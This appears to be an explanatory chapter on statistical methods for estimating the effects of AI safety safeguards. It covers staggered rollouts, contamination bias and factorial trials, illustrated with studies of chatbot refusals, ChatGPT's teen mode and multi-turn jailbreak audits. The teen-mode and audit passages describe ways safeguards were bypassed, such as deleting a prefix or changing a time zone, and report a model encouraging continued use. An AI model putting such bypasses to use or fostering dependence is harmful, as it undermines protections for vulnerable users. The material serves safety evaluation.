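When a regression gives each of a provider's measures its own indicator, the coefficient on one measure may pick up part of another's effect. Suppose a provider launches the referral message in regions A and C in month 2, then adds a boilerplate warning that has no effect in region A in month 3. The message again lowers harm by 1 in its first month and by 4 in its second.

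| Region | Measures | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Referral from month 2, warning from month 3 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| B | None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | Referral from month 2 | 20 | 19 | 16 |

Regions A and C have identical harm in every month, so a direct comparison shows no effect from the warning. But a two-way fixed effects regression with both indicators gives −2.2 for referral and −1.2 for the warning. The regression fits a single referral effect for both months. That estimate is too small for month 3, and because the warning's indicator is on only in month 3, its coefficient picks up part of the difference.

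The error can also make the warning look harmful. If the warning lowered harm by 4 at first but by only 1 after a month, as users began to ignore it, its coefficient would be +1.2.

This is an instance of a general result by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*. Each measure's coefficient is a weighted sum of its own effects, where some weights may be negative, plus a weighted sum of the other measures' effects. Leaving the other measures out of the regression produces a different bias, which can arise even if the measures are uncorrelated, but which can be smaller than the bias from including them all. In the application they study, the weights on other treatments are large, and one coefficient differs significantly from an estimate that avoids the problem.

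Like incongruent comparisons, this contamination can occur even when treatment is randomized. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2021) illustrates it with a simplified version of Project STAR, an American experiment that randomly assigned pupils within each school to a small class, a class with a teaching aide, or an ordinary class. In the paper's invented numbers, small classes have no effect in either school, and aides raise scores by 1 in only one of them.

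| | Small class | Aide | Ordinary class | Effect of an aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School 0 | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0 |
| School 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1 |

A regression with indicators for small classes, aides and schools gives small classes an effect of −0.47. It estimates a single effect of aides for both schools, about 0.29. This is too low for school 1, so the regression attributes part of the aides' benefit to the school itself and estimates that pupils there would score 0.53 in an ordinary class, when the true score is 0. Pupils in small classes score 0, so they seem to be about half a point behind. If the outcome were harm and the aides were a safeguard that worked in only one region, a useless second safeguard would appear to increase harm by 0.47.

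The bias disappears if the aides' effect is the same in both schools, or if the schools assign the two measures independently, so that some pupils get both. Even when neither is true, the bias is small if differences in the effect are unrelated to differences in how often each school uses the measures. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues find this pattern in the real Project STAR data, where effects varied considerably between schools but the bias was minimal. A safety team has more reason to worry, since it would probably use a measure most in the regions where that measure seemed to work best.

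Contamination and negative weights are separate problems. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that when schools assign pupils at random and the regression controls for school, a measure's own effects never get negative weights, though the effects of other measures can still contaminate its coefficient. A two-way fixed effects regression relies on common trends instead of random assignment and can have both problems.

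### Estimators that avoid treated controls

Econometricians have developed several estimators that do not use already-treated regions as controls. One by Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham and another by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters at each date, then average those effects with non-negative weights. A third, by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, compares regions that have just changed their treatment with regions that have not. In a staggered rollout, it measures the effect in the first period after adoption.

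In the example with two regions, this last estimator uses only the first comparison and gives −1. This has the right sign but leaves out the effect of −4 in region 2's second month, because region 1 also has the message by then and no untreated region remains. *Difference in Differences with Time-Varying Covariates* (2022) explains that, without further assumptions, difference-in-differences cannot recover effects in periods when everyone is treated. If the provider had kept a third region without the message, an analyst could have estimated all three effects and averaged them to get −2.

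These estimators still depend on common trends. If a provider launches a safeguard first in a region where harm has just spiked, harm there will often fall even without the safeguard. Comparing that region with calmer ones then makes the safeguard look more effective than it is.

In some rollouts, the correction makes little difference. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its internal AI assistant. Many employees padded their numbers, and 31% of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work. In July 2025, head office lowered the target to 100 in a memo that some branches took as binding and others as guidance. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and 8 more by December, while 15 kept the old target all year.

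| Effect of the lower target | Two-way fixed effects | Sun and Abraham |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per employee per month | −28.69 | −31.39 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −25.97 | −26.72 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.72 | −4.67 |
| Monthly sales (logarithm) | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The two methods lead to the same conclusions. Most of the lost queries were padding, and sales rose by 7 or 8% among the sales staff, the only employees whose output Gong and colleagues could measure.

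The rollout dates help explain the agreement. The lowest weight is in December, for the branches that switched in July. Those branches had the lower target for 6 of the 10 months in the data, and 27 of the 42 branches had it by December. If all branches count equally, the formula gives 1 − 0.600 − 0.643 + 0.336 = 0.093, which is positive, so no branch has a negative weight in any month. The 15 branches that never switched keep the weights positive by providing untreated controls throughout. The effect on queries also appeared at once and lasted, so using early adopters as controls would have caused little bias.

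### Measures launched together

None of these estimators can separate the effects of measures that are always introduced together. Suppose a provider introduces the filter and the referral message region by region, turning both on the same day in each. A clean comparison with regions that have neither gives −5. Effects of −4 and −1 fit that result, but so do −5 and 0, or −6 and +1. Adding more regions makes the −5 more precise but doesn't show how much of it comes from each measure.

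The −5 is still a correct estimate of what the launch did, just as the reduced form was for the earlier software release.

To estimate each safeguard's effect separately, the analyst needs some regions where the safeguards start on different dates. If one region gets the filter a month before the referral message, comparing it with an untreated region during that month gives the effect of the filter alone. Finding the effect of the message is harder, because the filter's effect may change in the following month. The analyst needs another region that got the filter at the same time but has not yet received the message, just as region C provided the comparison for the warning.

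## What natural experiments on deployed AI systems show

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an instrumental-variable estimate of the effect of a bundle of safety measures on a deployed AI system. The field therefore has no known case of a sign reversal, or of an analyst checking for one and ruling it out. The nearest evidence comes from three studies published in 2026, which compare refused requests with answered ones, ChatGPT before and after a launch, and successive versions of the model behind ChatGPT. None of them divides a reduced form by a first stage, so they can't have the negative weights of an instrumental-variable ratio. A sign reversal depends on whether safeguards move in opposite directions and how unequal their effects are, and the studies offer some evidence on both.

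### Refusals that happen by chance

A chatbot's answer to a given prompt is partly random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this randomness to estimate how refusals affect users' willingness to continue. In the logs of one version of GPT-4 Turbo, for example, ten conversations open with the same request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and complied once.

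A direct experiment would be hard to run. The provider would have to grant risky requests that it normally refuses, and companies that build products on another firm's model can't adjust its refusals. Kireyev instead uses 354,127 conversations with 15 models from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The treatment is a refusal in the model's first response, and the outcome is whether the user then sends another message. The analysis keeps only conversations whose opening message scored above a low threshold on an automatic test for risky content. Most refusals occur in these conversations.

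Most prompts have no exact duplicate, so the study adjusts for their content in four ways. The simplest pairs refused and answered conversations with similar risk scores. The second also requires the prompts to have similar meanings. The third, which is the main estimator, uses every conversation. It predicts from the prompt how likely the model was to refuse and how likely the user was to continue, and combines the two predictions so that in a large sample the estimate is right if either prediction is right. The fourth does the same but leaves out conversations with a predicted chance of refusal below 10% or above 90%.

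Some models appear in more than one pool of conversations, so there are 19 combinations of model and pool. The main estimate is reasonably precise for 13 of them.

| Model | Pool | Effect of a refusal on re-engagement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
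| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
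| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no safety training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven rows, a refusal clearly makes users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect is indistinguishable from zero. These models are all old, and people who use free research chatbots are not typical customers, so the sizes of the effects matter less than the pattern. The two estimates for GPT-4o are quite different, which suggests that the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

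Adjustment matters a lot for some models. Users whom Koala-13b refuses are 21 points less likely to continue than its other users, but adjustment shrinks the gap to 3 points. Refused requests tend to come from people who would soon have left anyway.

The positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo would mean that refusals keep users talking. If every conversation came from a different person, the confidence interval would run from 6.0 to 10.3 and the estimate would look reliable. But 76% of these conversations come from users who had more than one, and accounting for this gives the much wider interval in the table. Kireyev traces the estimate to persistent users. After a refusal, 41% of all follow-up messages are empty, which makes the model try again, often successfully. Of the non-empty messages, 78% repeat or escalate the refused request. Comparing only conversations from different users shrinks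 the estimate to +1.9, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3.

This design has no instrument. The random draws that tip a model toward refusing might have served as one, but the logs don't record them. Kireyev has to assume that, for prompts with the same content and risk score, nothing else influences both the refusal and the user's decision to continue (selection on observables). This assumption could fail if, for example, the model responds to signs of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around its safeguards) that the content measure misses. For six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. For the others, a weaker factor could overturn it, or there are too few matched pairs to tell.

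The measured outcome is also engagement rather than harm. A user who leaves after a refusal may have given up a dangerous plan or may have gone to another chatbot, and a user who stays may still be seeking the refused content. The 17-point fall in re-engagement therefore doesn't show whether refusals prevent a lot of harm or none.

Refusals also come in different versions, from one line of boilerplate to a longer explanation. Kireyev follows VanderWeele and Hernan in interpreting each estimate as the effect of whatever mix of refusals the model actually produced. For GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, Kireyev splits refusals at their median length. Short refusals lower re-engagement by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. Since each group contains half the refusals, each should get a weight of about one half, and their average of −13.1 is close to the overall estimate of −13.4. No version gets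 a negative weight, because every comparison is between some kind of refusal and an answer.

That would change if someone used a model update as an instrument for refusals. Suppose an update cut terse refusals by 3 percentage points and raised long ones by 5. The refusal rate would rise by 2 points, the weights would be −1.5 and 2.5, and the estimate would be

−1.5 × (−16.6) + 2.5 × (−9.6) = +0.9.

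Refusals would seem to keep users in the conversation, even though both terse and long refusals drive them away. The confidence intervals for the two effects overlap (−25.2 to −8.0 for terse refusals and −14.6 to −4.5 for long ones), so the true effects may be closer together. If they are, reversing the sign would take a larger swap between the two kinds.

### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

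On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI places users in it automatically if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The fullest independent account is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published in October by part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media. It describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. Some of the components are older than the launch, and others were new:

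- Study mode, which offers hints and questions instead of answers, and Study Hours, during which a teen's new chats start in that mode
- reminders to use Study mode for homework and to take breaks
- a filter for sensitive content that teens can't switch off
- alerts to parents who have linked their account to their child's, which now cover eating disorders as well as suicide, self-harm and violence
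- rules against romantic language and against implying that the chatbot has feelings

The Institute tested teen accounts in July and early August, before the launch, and repeated the tests afterward, between 25 August and 28 September. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each. Three child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The answers to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds changed as follows:

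| Share of responses that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Name a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refer to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Mention a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Do at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Suggest telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Use urgent language such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

These averages combine topics that changed very differently. The share of responses mentioning a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 64% to 32% on psychosis, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering some kind of resource stayed at 88%. Safety questions, such as whether the user felt faint right now, almost disappeared. Nearly every response to a crisis prompt contained a question before the launch, compared with 13% afterwards.

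Several protections held. ChatGPT refused sexual and romantic role-play in both rounds, and it generally did not explain how to commit suicide, self-harm or restrict food. The psychiatrists judged much of the advice after the launch clinically sound, and better than before in some areas. The rules about feelings made little visible difference. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me" in both rounds.

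Parental alerts were unreliable. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. Accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after it came within an hour. Teens could also easily get around features meant to keep them in a protected mode. They could leave Study Hours by deleting a prefix from the message box, and avoid Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, by changing the device's time zone. Accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to teen mode over a week and about 1,000 prompts, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

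OpenAI disputes much of this. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's response that Study Hours is designed to let teens leave, that estimating a user's age can take up to two weeks, and that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than the required three hours or so, and others for longer. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written for the Institute, reports that alerts also failed well after that period, so the objection about linking weakens the finding but does not remove it. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies.

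OpenAI also says that its own, larger data show more hotline information reaching under-18 users over the same period. Both could be right, because the Institute measured how often a fixed set of prompts led to a hotline. The number of hotlines shown to teens would also rise if more teens raised these subjects, or if OpenAI identified more users as teens.

### What the teen tests say about weights

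Only the date separates the Institute's two rounds, so, as the Institute acknowledges, any change in the underlying model between July and September would look like an effect of teen mode. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both rounds would have helped separate the two, since a new model would probably have changed those answers too. The bundle also changed during the second round, because OpenAI introduced the features gradually and the eating-disorder alerts went live only on 10 September. The tests measure what ChatGPT wrote to adults posing as teens, so they don't estimate harm to real teens.

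Natural experiments on deployed AI systems show parts of a bundle moving in opposite directions. Suppose an analyst scored each crisis response by how many of four elements it contained: a hotline, a specific professional, a general medical resource and advice to tell an adult. The average score fell from 2.34 to 2.12, because the first three elements fell by 0.29 in total while advice to tell an adult rose by 0.07. With the launch as the instrument, that advice would have a weight of 0.07 / (−0.22), or −0.32. If all four elements help, the estimate would have the wrong sign only if the advice were more than about four times as effective as the other elements are on average (0.29 / 0.07).

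A broader score is riskier. Suppose it also gave one point for each of three homework features that every teen account gained. The score would then rise by 2.78 points, and the three kinds of referral would get negative weights totaling −0.10. Even with such small negative weights, the estimate could have the wrong sign, because homework features probably have almost no effect on self-harm. If they have no effect at all, the sign flips once a referral prevents more than about a quarter as much self-harm as advice to tell an adult. The launch would then have raised both self-harm and the score, so safeguards as a whole would appear to cause self-harm.

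### Health advice across model versions

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studies real conversations instead of test prompts. The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which contain 15,555 health conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Another company's AI model rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7. The researchers count a conversation as high-risk if any response scored 3 or less, and about one in five conversations met that threshold.

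One might expect the share to fall as OpenAI improved its models. It rose in all four countries from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data, did better than GPT-5.1, with the largest gains in Nigeria and India. The GPT-5.2 figures are the least certain because they come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

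Changes in who asks or what they ask could produce such a trend. The same ordering remains after adjustment for topic and country. It also appears among the 240 people who asked health questions of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, with 19.0% of GPT-5 conversations and 27.8% of GPT-5.1 conversations being high-risk. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between users, but the GPT-5.1 conversations still happened later, perhaps when some users were sicker or trusted the chatbot with harder questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella accept that they can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of timing, and claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT improved.

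The way Roy Chowdhury and Garimella score conversations may also contribute. A conversation gets the rating of its worst response, so a longer one has more chances to count as high-risk even if each answer is just as safe. They suggest that newer models may sustain longer conversations. Comparing single responses would be more informative about the safeguards.

An upgrade changes a model's knowledge, style and readiness to answer along with any safety training, so these data can't isolate the effect of the safety training. Suppose an analyst counted the safeguards OpenAI announced with each model and used the release as an instrument for that count. The estimate would probably imply that more safeguards cause more dangerous advice. The release would violate the exclusion restriction because it changed more than the safeguards, and negative weights could bias the estimate further. Roy Chowdhury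 and Garimella think that newer models may refuse less, which would mean that upgrades removed one safeguard while adding others. The study doesn't measure individual safeguards, so this is a guess.

A second set of ratings shows how much a safeguard's effect could differ between users. When the AI judge was also given what users had disclosed in earlier conversations, it rated about a quarter of the apparently safe conversations as high-risk. For example, advice to do heavy exercises is dangerous for someone who has had surgery on the small intestine. A warning about hernias might prevent serious harm to that user and do nothing for most others.

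### Possible instruments

Ordinary product decisions could supply better variation than any of these studies had.

**Rollout waves** are the most promising natural experiments. If a provider gives a bundle to some accounts weeks before others, and the order is unrelated to risk, the wave is close to a randomly assigned instrument. OpenAI introduced the teen features gradually, but an outside analyst would need to know how it chose the order and which accounts had the features on which dates. Friends in different waves might also share a chatbot account or compare answers, which would weaken the contrast between waves. Analysts who combine many waves in one regression also need to avoid using accounts that already have the bundle as controls, because doing so can produce the negative weights found in staggered rollouts.

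With an age cutoff, an analyst can compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, who should be very similar apart from teen mode. But the analyst needs true dates of birth, because a 17-year-old who wants fewer restrictions can register as 19. A comparison based on stated ages would therefore count the teens most eager to avoid safeguards as adults. With true ages, these users only weaken the first stage. Turning 18 also brings other changes, such as leaving school, that might affect the outcome directly.

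A legal deadline forces a change on a date that the provider didn't choose. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, a new California law will require providers to turn off certain advertising and data settings for teens in the state. An analyst could compare Californian teens with teens elsewhere, before and after the deadline. The comparison fails if a company makes the change early, or makes it everywhere at once, as it might to avoid maintaining two versions. This law is also a better instrument for studying privacy than self-harm.

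**A regional launch** gives the bundle to one country or state first. This may violate the independence assumption, because a company may start where regulators are strictest or where something has recently gone wrong. The components may also differ between places. The value of a helpline referral, for example, depends on the quality of the local helpline, so the bundle's effect in one country may be a poor guide to its effect in another.

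In a few cases, timing would isolate the effect of a single component. The eating-disorder alerts went live more than three weeks after the announcement of ChatGPT for Teens, and only parents with linked accounts could receive them. An analyst with OpenAI's data could compare linked and unlinked teens before and after 10 September, assuming that both groups would have followed the same trend without the alerts. The few hours between linking two accounts and the start of alerts allow another comparison, but they probably include too few crises for it to be useful.

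### What would move safeguards in opposite directions

With AI products, there are at least three ways in which an instrument could move one component against the total.

A new safeguard may replace an old one, and the homework tests look like a mild case of this. Before the launch, ChatGPT completed about 80% of the assignments that testers gave it outside Study mode. Afterwards, it completed all 80 assignments, and a reminder about Study mode appeared in 91% of runs. The reminder, which a student can ignore, seems to have replaced whatever had stopped ChatGPT in a fifth of cases. An analyst who counts features would record the reminder but miss what it replaced. An analyst who counts refusals would have the same problem with models that give a partial, safe answer where older ones refused.

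Safeguards may also compete for limited time. Every extra check takes time, so a provider that promises fast replies may simplify one classifier to make room for another. No public data show how often this happens. Safeguards can also compete for space within an answer. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, messages were about half as long, and hotlines, professional referrals and safety questions became rarer, while advice to tell an adult, which takes only a few words, became more common. The shorter format may well explain both changes, though the Institute's tests can't establish that.

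The third possibility is a rollback at launch. A provider that knows a measure annoys users may wait to relax it until a release that adds several new safeguards. Kireyev found that refusals often end conversations, which suggests a commercial motive. The results also show a partial rollback, with GPT-4 refusing 11% of the riskiest prompts in its March 2023 version, 42% in November 2023 and 26% in January 2024. If OpenAI added any other safeguard in January, that safeguard and the refusal rate moved in opposite directions.

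### When a whole bundle switches on at once

None of this matters much if a provider turns on an entire bundle for everyone in a wave and removes nothing, because no component can then have a negative weight. The first stage is 1, since every account in the wave has the bundle and no other account does. If accounts in the wave have 17 harmful conversations per 10,000 and the rest have 20, the launch lowered harm by 3 per 10,000, and dividing by the first stage doesn't change that estimate. As with the earlier software release, this difference between the groups (the reduced form) is enough to decide whether to extend the launch to the remaining accounts, even if the provider removed an old safeguard without announcing it.

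The ratio is needed again when the bundle reaches only some of the people in a wave. Suppose age estimation places half of the wave's teens in teen mode, and harm among all its teens falls by 1. The ratio is −1 divided by 0.5, or −2, which is the effect on the teens the software identified, provided that the launch did not affect the others. A regulator deciding on the launch as it stands should use the −1. The −2 is relevant to improving age estimation only if the teens the software misses would respond like those it identifies.

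Even then, the comparison may be between two kinds of protection. Fried reports that while OpenAI is estimating a user's age, it applies added content protections that are weaker than those in teen mode. A teen who moves from the interim protections to the full set is therefore switching between versions of the treatment. An analyst who records only whether an account has any added protection would miss that switch. Parental alerts are available only where a parent and teen have linked their accounts, so the reduced form would understate what the launch could do if more families linked their accounts and the alerts were effective.

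## Controlled tests that change one safeguard at a time

A company that trains its own models can avoid the weighting problem by building two versions of a model that differ in one safeguard, giving both the same requests, and comparing the answers. The difference is the effect of that safeguard alone, and measuring it requires no instrument or composite score. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025, when it replaced its method for training models to refuse dangerous requests.

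### Replacing refusals with partial answers

Refusal training, the older method, taught a model to decide from the wording of a request whether to answer in full or refuse, which made the safeguard brittle. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows two requests for the same details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

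The new method, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. During training, the model earns a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little, even though it is safe. The model therefore learns to give general information or suggest a safer alternative when it shouldn't give the details.

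Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The models in the matched pair have the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training details, and differ only in the safety method. The production pair is o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, but these models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's safety policy judged answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT requests related to illicit behavior.

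| | Matched: refusal | Matched: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model in the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

In both pairs, the new method goes with much more helpful and somewhat safer answers. The share of answers rated plainly unsafe also fell, by a third in the matched pair and by half in the production pair.

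The two comparisons differ in how much safety improved and on which requests. The average safety rating rose about twice as much in the production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, as in the matched pair (0.13 against 0.06). An AI grader's results on about 9,000 requests show where the pairs differ. On requests with an unclear purpose, both pairs became safer. On openly malicious requests, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 10 percentage points more often than o3, but the matched pair showed no overall gain, and its safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, GPT-5 Thinking was again much safer than o3, while the two matched models were about equally safe.

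Someone who had only the production pair would credit safe-completion training with all of these gains. The matched pair suggests that the gains on malicious and biological requests came from something else that changed between o3 and GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues favor another explanation, that the method works better in a stronger model. Choosing between these explanations would require a version of GPT-5 trained with the old method. OpenAI's public summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, charts only the production pair.

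The matched test is limited because OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and because the swap changed the example answers as well as the reward, so it is still a small bundle. But the test is a real example of the problem with counting refusals. Refusals became rarer while answers became slightly safer, so an analyst who used the swap as an instrument for the refusal rate might conclude that refusals cause unsafe answers.

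### GPT-4o, GPT-5 and 120 prompts

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a much less favorable conclusion about GPT-5. Its report, *The Illusion of AI Safety*, compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its answers, against 9% for GPT-4o. The group blamed safe-completion training, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

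The comparison can't support that explanation because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, including its conversational style, as the jump from 9% to 99% shows. A model that always offers to do more may give more harmful answers under any safety method.

OpenAI's experiments don't prove the Center wrong either, because their prompts covered illicit activity, hate, erotic content and sensitive information, but not self-harm. A safety method could easily work well on questions about explosives and badly on questions about eating disorders. Running the Center's 120 prompts on OpenAI's matched pair would test the claim directly.

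The difference of 11 answers could also be partly chance. If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 3 percentage points fewer harmful answers to 22 points more. Both models received the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt might give a narrower interval.

OpenAI replied that the Center had missed the company's latest improvements. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that the company cited an early-October update to GPT-5, automatic routing of some conversations to safer models, and parental controls. OpenAI also said that the Center had used GPT-5 through the API, the interface for software developers, rather than through the ChatGPT app, which has more safeguards.

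OpenAI's own scores support the point about timing, since two models with the same name behaved very differently. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the GPT-5 of 15 August with that of 3 October on deliberately difficult tests. The score for handling mental-health conversations rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the score for requests showing an intent to self-harm rose from 0.874 to 0.933. The mental-health test did not exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran it on that version afterward.

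However, OpenAI combined further training with changes to the product that autumn, so we can't credit the improvement to one measure either. These findings are also out of date. By June 2026 the free ChatGPT app was serving GPT-5.3-mini and GPT-5.5. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a new test, published by the Center in November, in which 41% of answers to simulated children were harmful.

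### The model and the product around it

OpenAI's objection about the API raises the broader question of how much protection comes from the model and how much from the filters and instructions the company adds in its app. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to separate the two by running the same attacks through the API and the app. In each attack, an AI model played a user who began with a harmless question and worked toward a dangerous one over up to 20 messages. An attack counted as successful if another AI model judged that the chatbot had fully complied. The 420 attacks, in English and French, covered six kinds of harm named in a Canadian bill.

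| Product | Successful attacks through the API | Successful attacks in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

The difference between the two columns measures the effect of everything added in the app only if both columns describe the same model. For ChatGPT, the API tests used GPT-5.3-chat, but the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and occasionally the stronger GPT-5.5. The fall from 62% to 38% could therefore come from the app's safeguards, the different models, or both. Gemini's app also served a lighter model in 40% of cases. Claude's API and app used the same model, but so few attacks succeeded through the API that the app could barely reduce the number further.

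Meta AI gives clearer evidence of protection outside the model, because its app visibly blocked 87% of the attacks. But the app blocked the harmless opening messages, so the same filter would probably stop many innocent users.

Outsiders can also try to rebuild the app piece by piece. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, asked seven systems the same questions through the API and the chatbot app, using nine tests of general ability, factual reliability, social bias and flattery. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. They then added publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions to the API requests, and separately varied the model's settings. These changes sometimes altered the answers but did not reliably close the gap. Wang and colleagues could also match the models only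 approximately, so they don't attribute the gap to any one layer.

A new Gemini release during the audit allowed a cleaner comparison. Steel and colleagues repeated the API attacks on the new model with the same targets, attacking models and judging models. The overall success rate changed little, rising from 58% to 62%. But successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while successful cyberbullying attacks rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. These counts are small, and repeated attacks often gave different results, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. Still, an average over several harms can hide large changes in opposite directions, just as a safeguard score can hide opposite changes in its components.

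The audit also shows how easily one safeguard's effect can be mistaken for another's. Among the attacks about self-harm, 6% succeeded when the chatbot had mentioned a crisis resource and 37% when it had not. A cautious model is likely both to mention a crisis resource and to refuse, so the gap doesn't show that the mention prevents harmful answers. Measuring its effect requires adding or removing the mention while leaving the other safeguards unchanged.

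### Two safeguards, four groups

A factorial trial does this for several safeguards at once. With two safeguards, the provider randomly divides accounts into four groups, or arms, which get neither, only the filter, only the referral message, or both. Suppose the numbers of harmful conversations per 10,000 are as follows.

| | No referral | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 19 |
| Filter | 16 | 16 |

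The filter lowers harm by 4 on its own and by 3 when accounts also have the referral message. Its main effect is the average of these, −3.5. The referral message lowers harm by 1 on its own and has no added effect when accounts also have the filter, so its main effect is −0.5.

The interaction is the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects:

(16 − 20) − [(16 − 20) + (19 − 20)] = −4 − (−5) = +1

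Here the safeguards overlap, perhaps because the filter stops conversations in which a referral would have helped. Launching both at once would allow only a comparison of 20 with 16, which would not reveal the overlap.

The earlier guarantee about measures that go up together assumed that each measure helps whatever the setting of the other, and interactions can violate that assumption. Suppose the arm with both safeguards had 21 harmful conversations, one more than the arm with neither, perhaps because users who are blocked and then sent to a helpline become angry and find a way around the filter. Each safeguard would reduce harm on its own, but adding both would increase it. An estimate showing harm would then be correct and would not involve a negative weight.

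The design uses accounts efficiently because every account contributes to the estimates of both main effects. But with arms of equal size and similar variation in each, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so estimating the interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many accounts.

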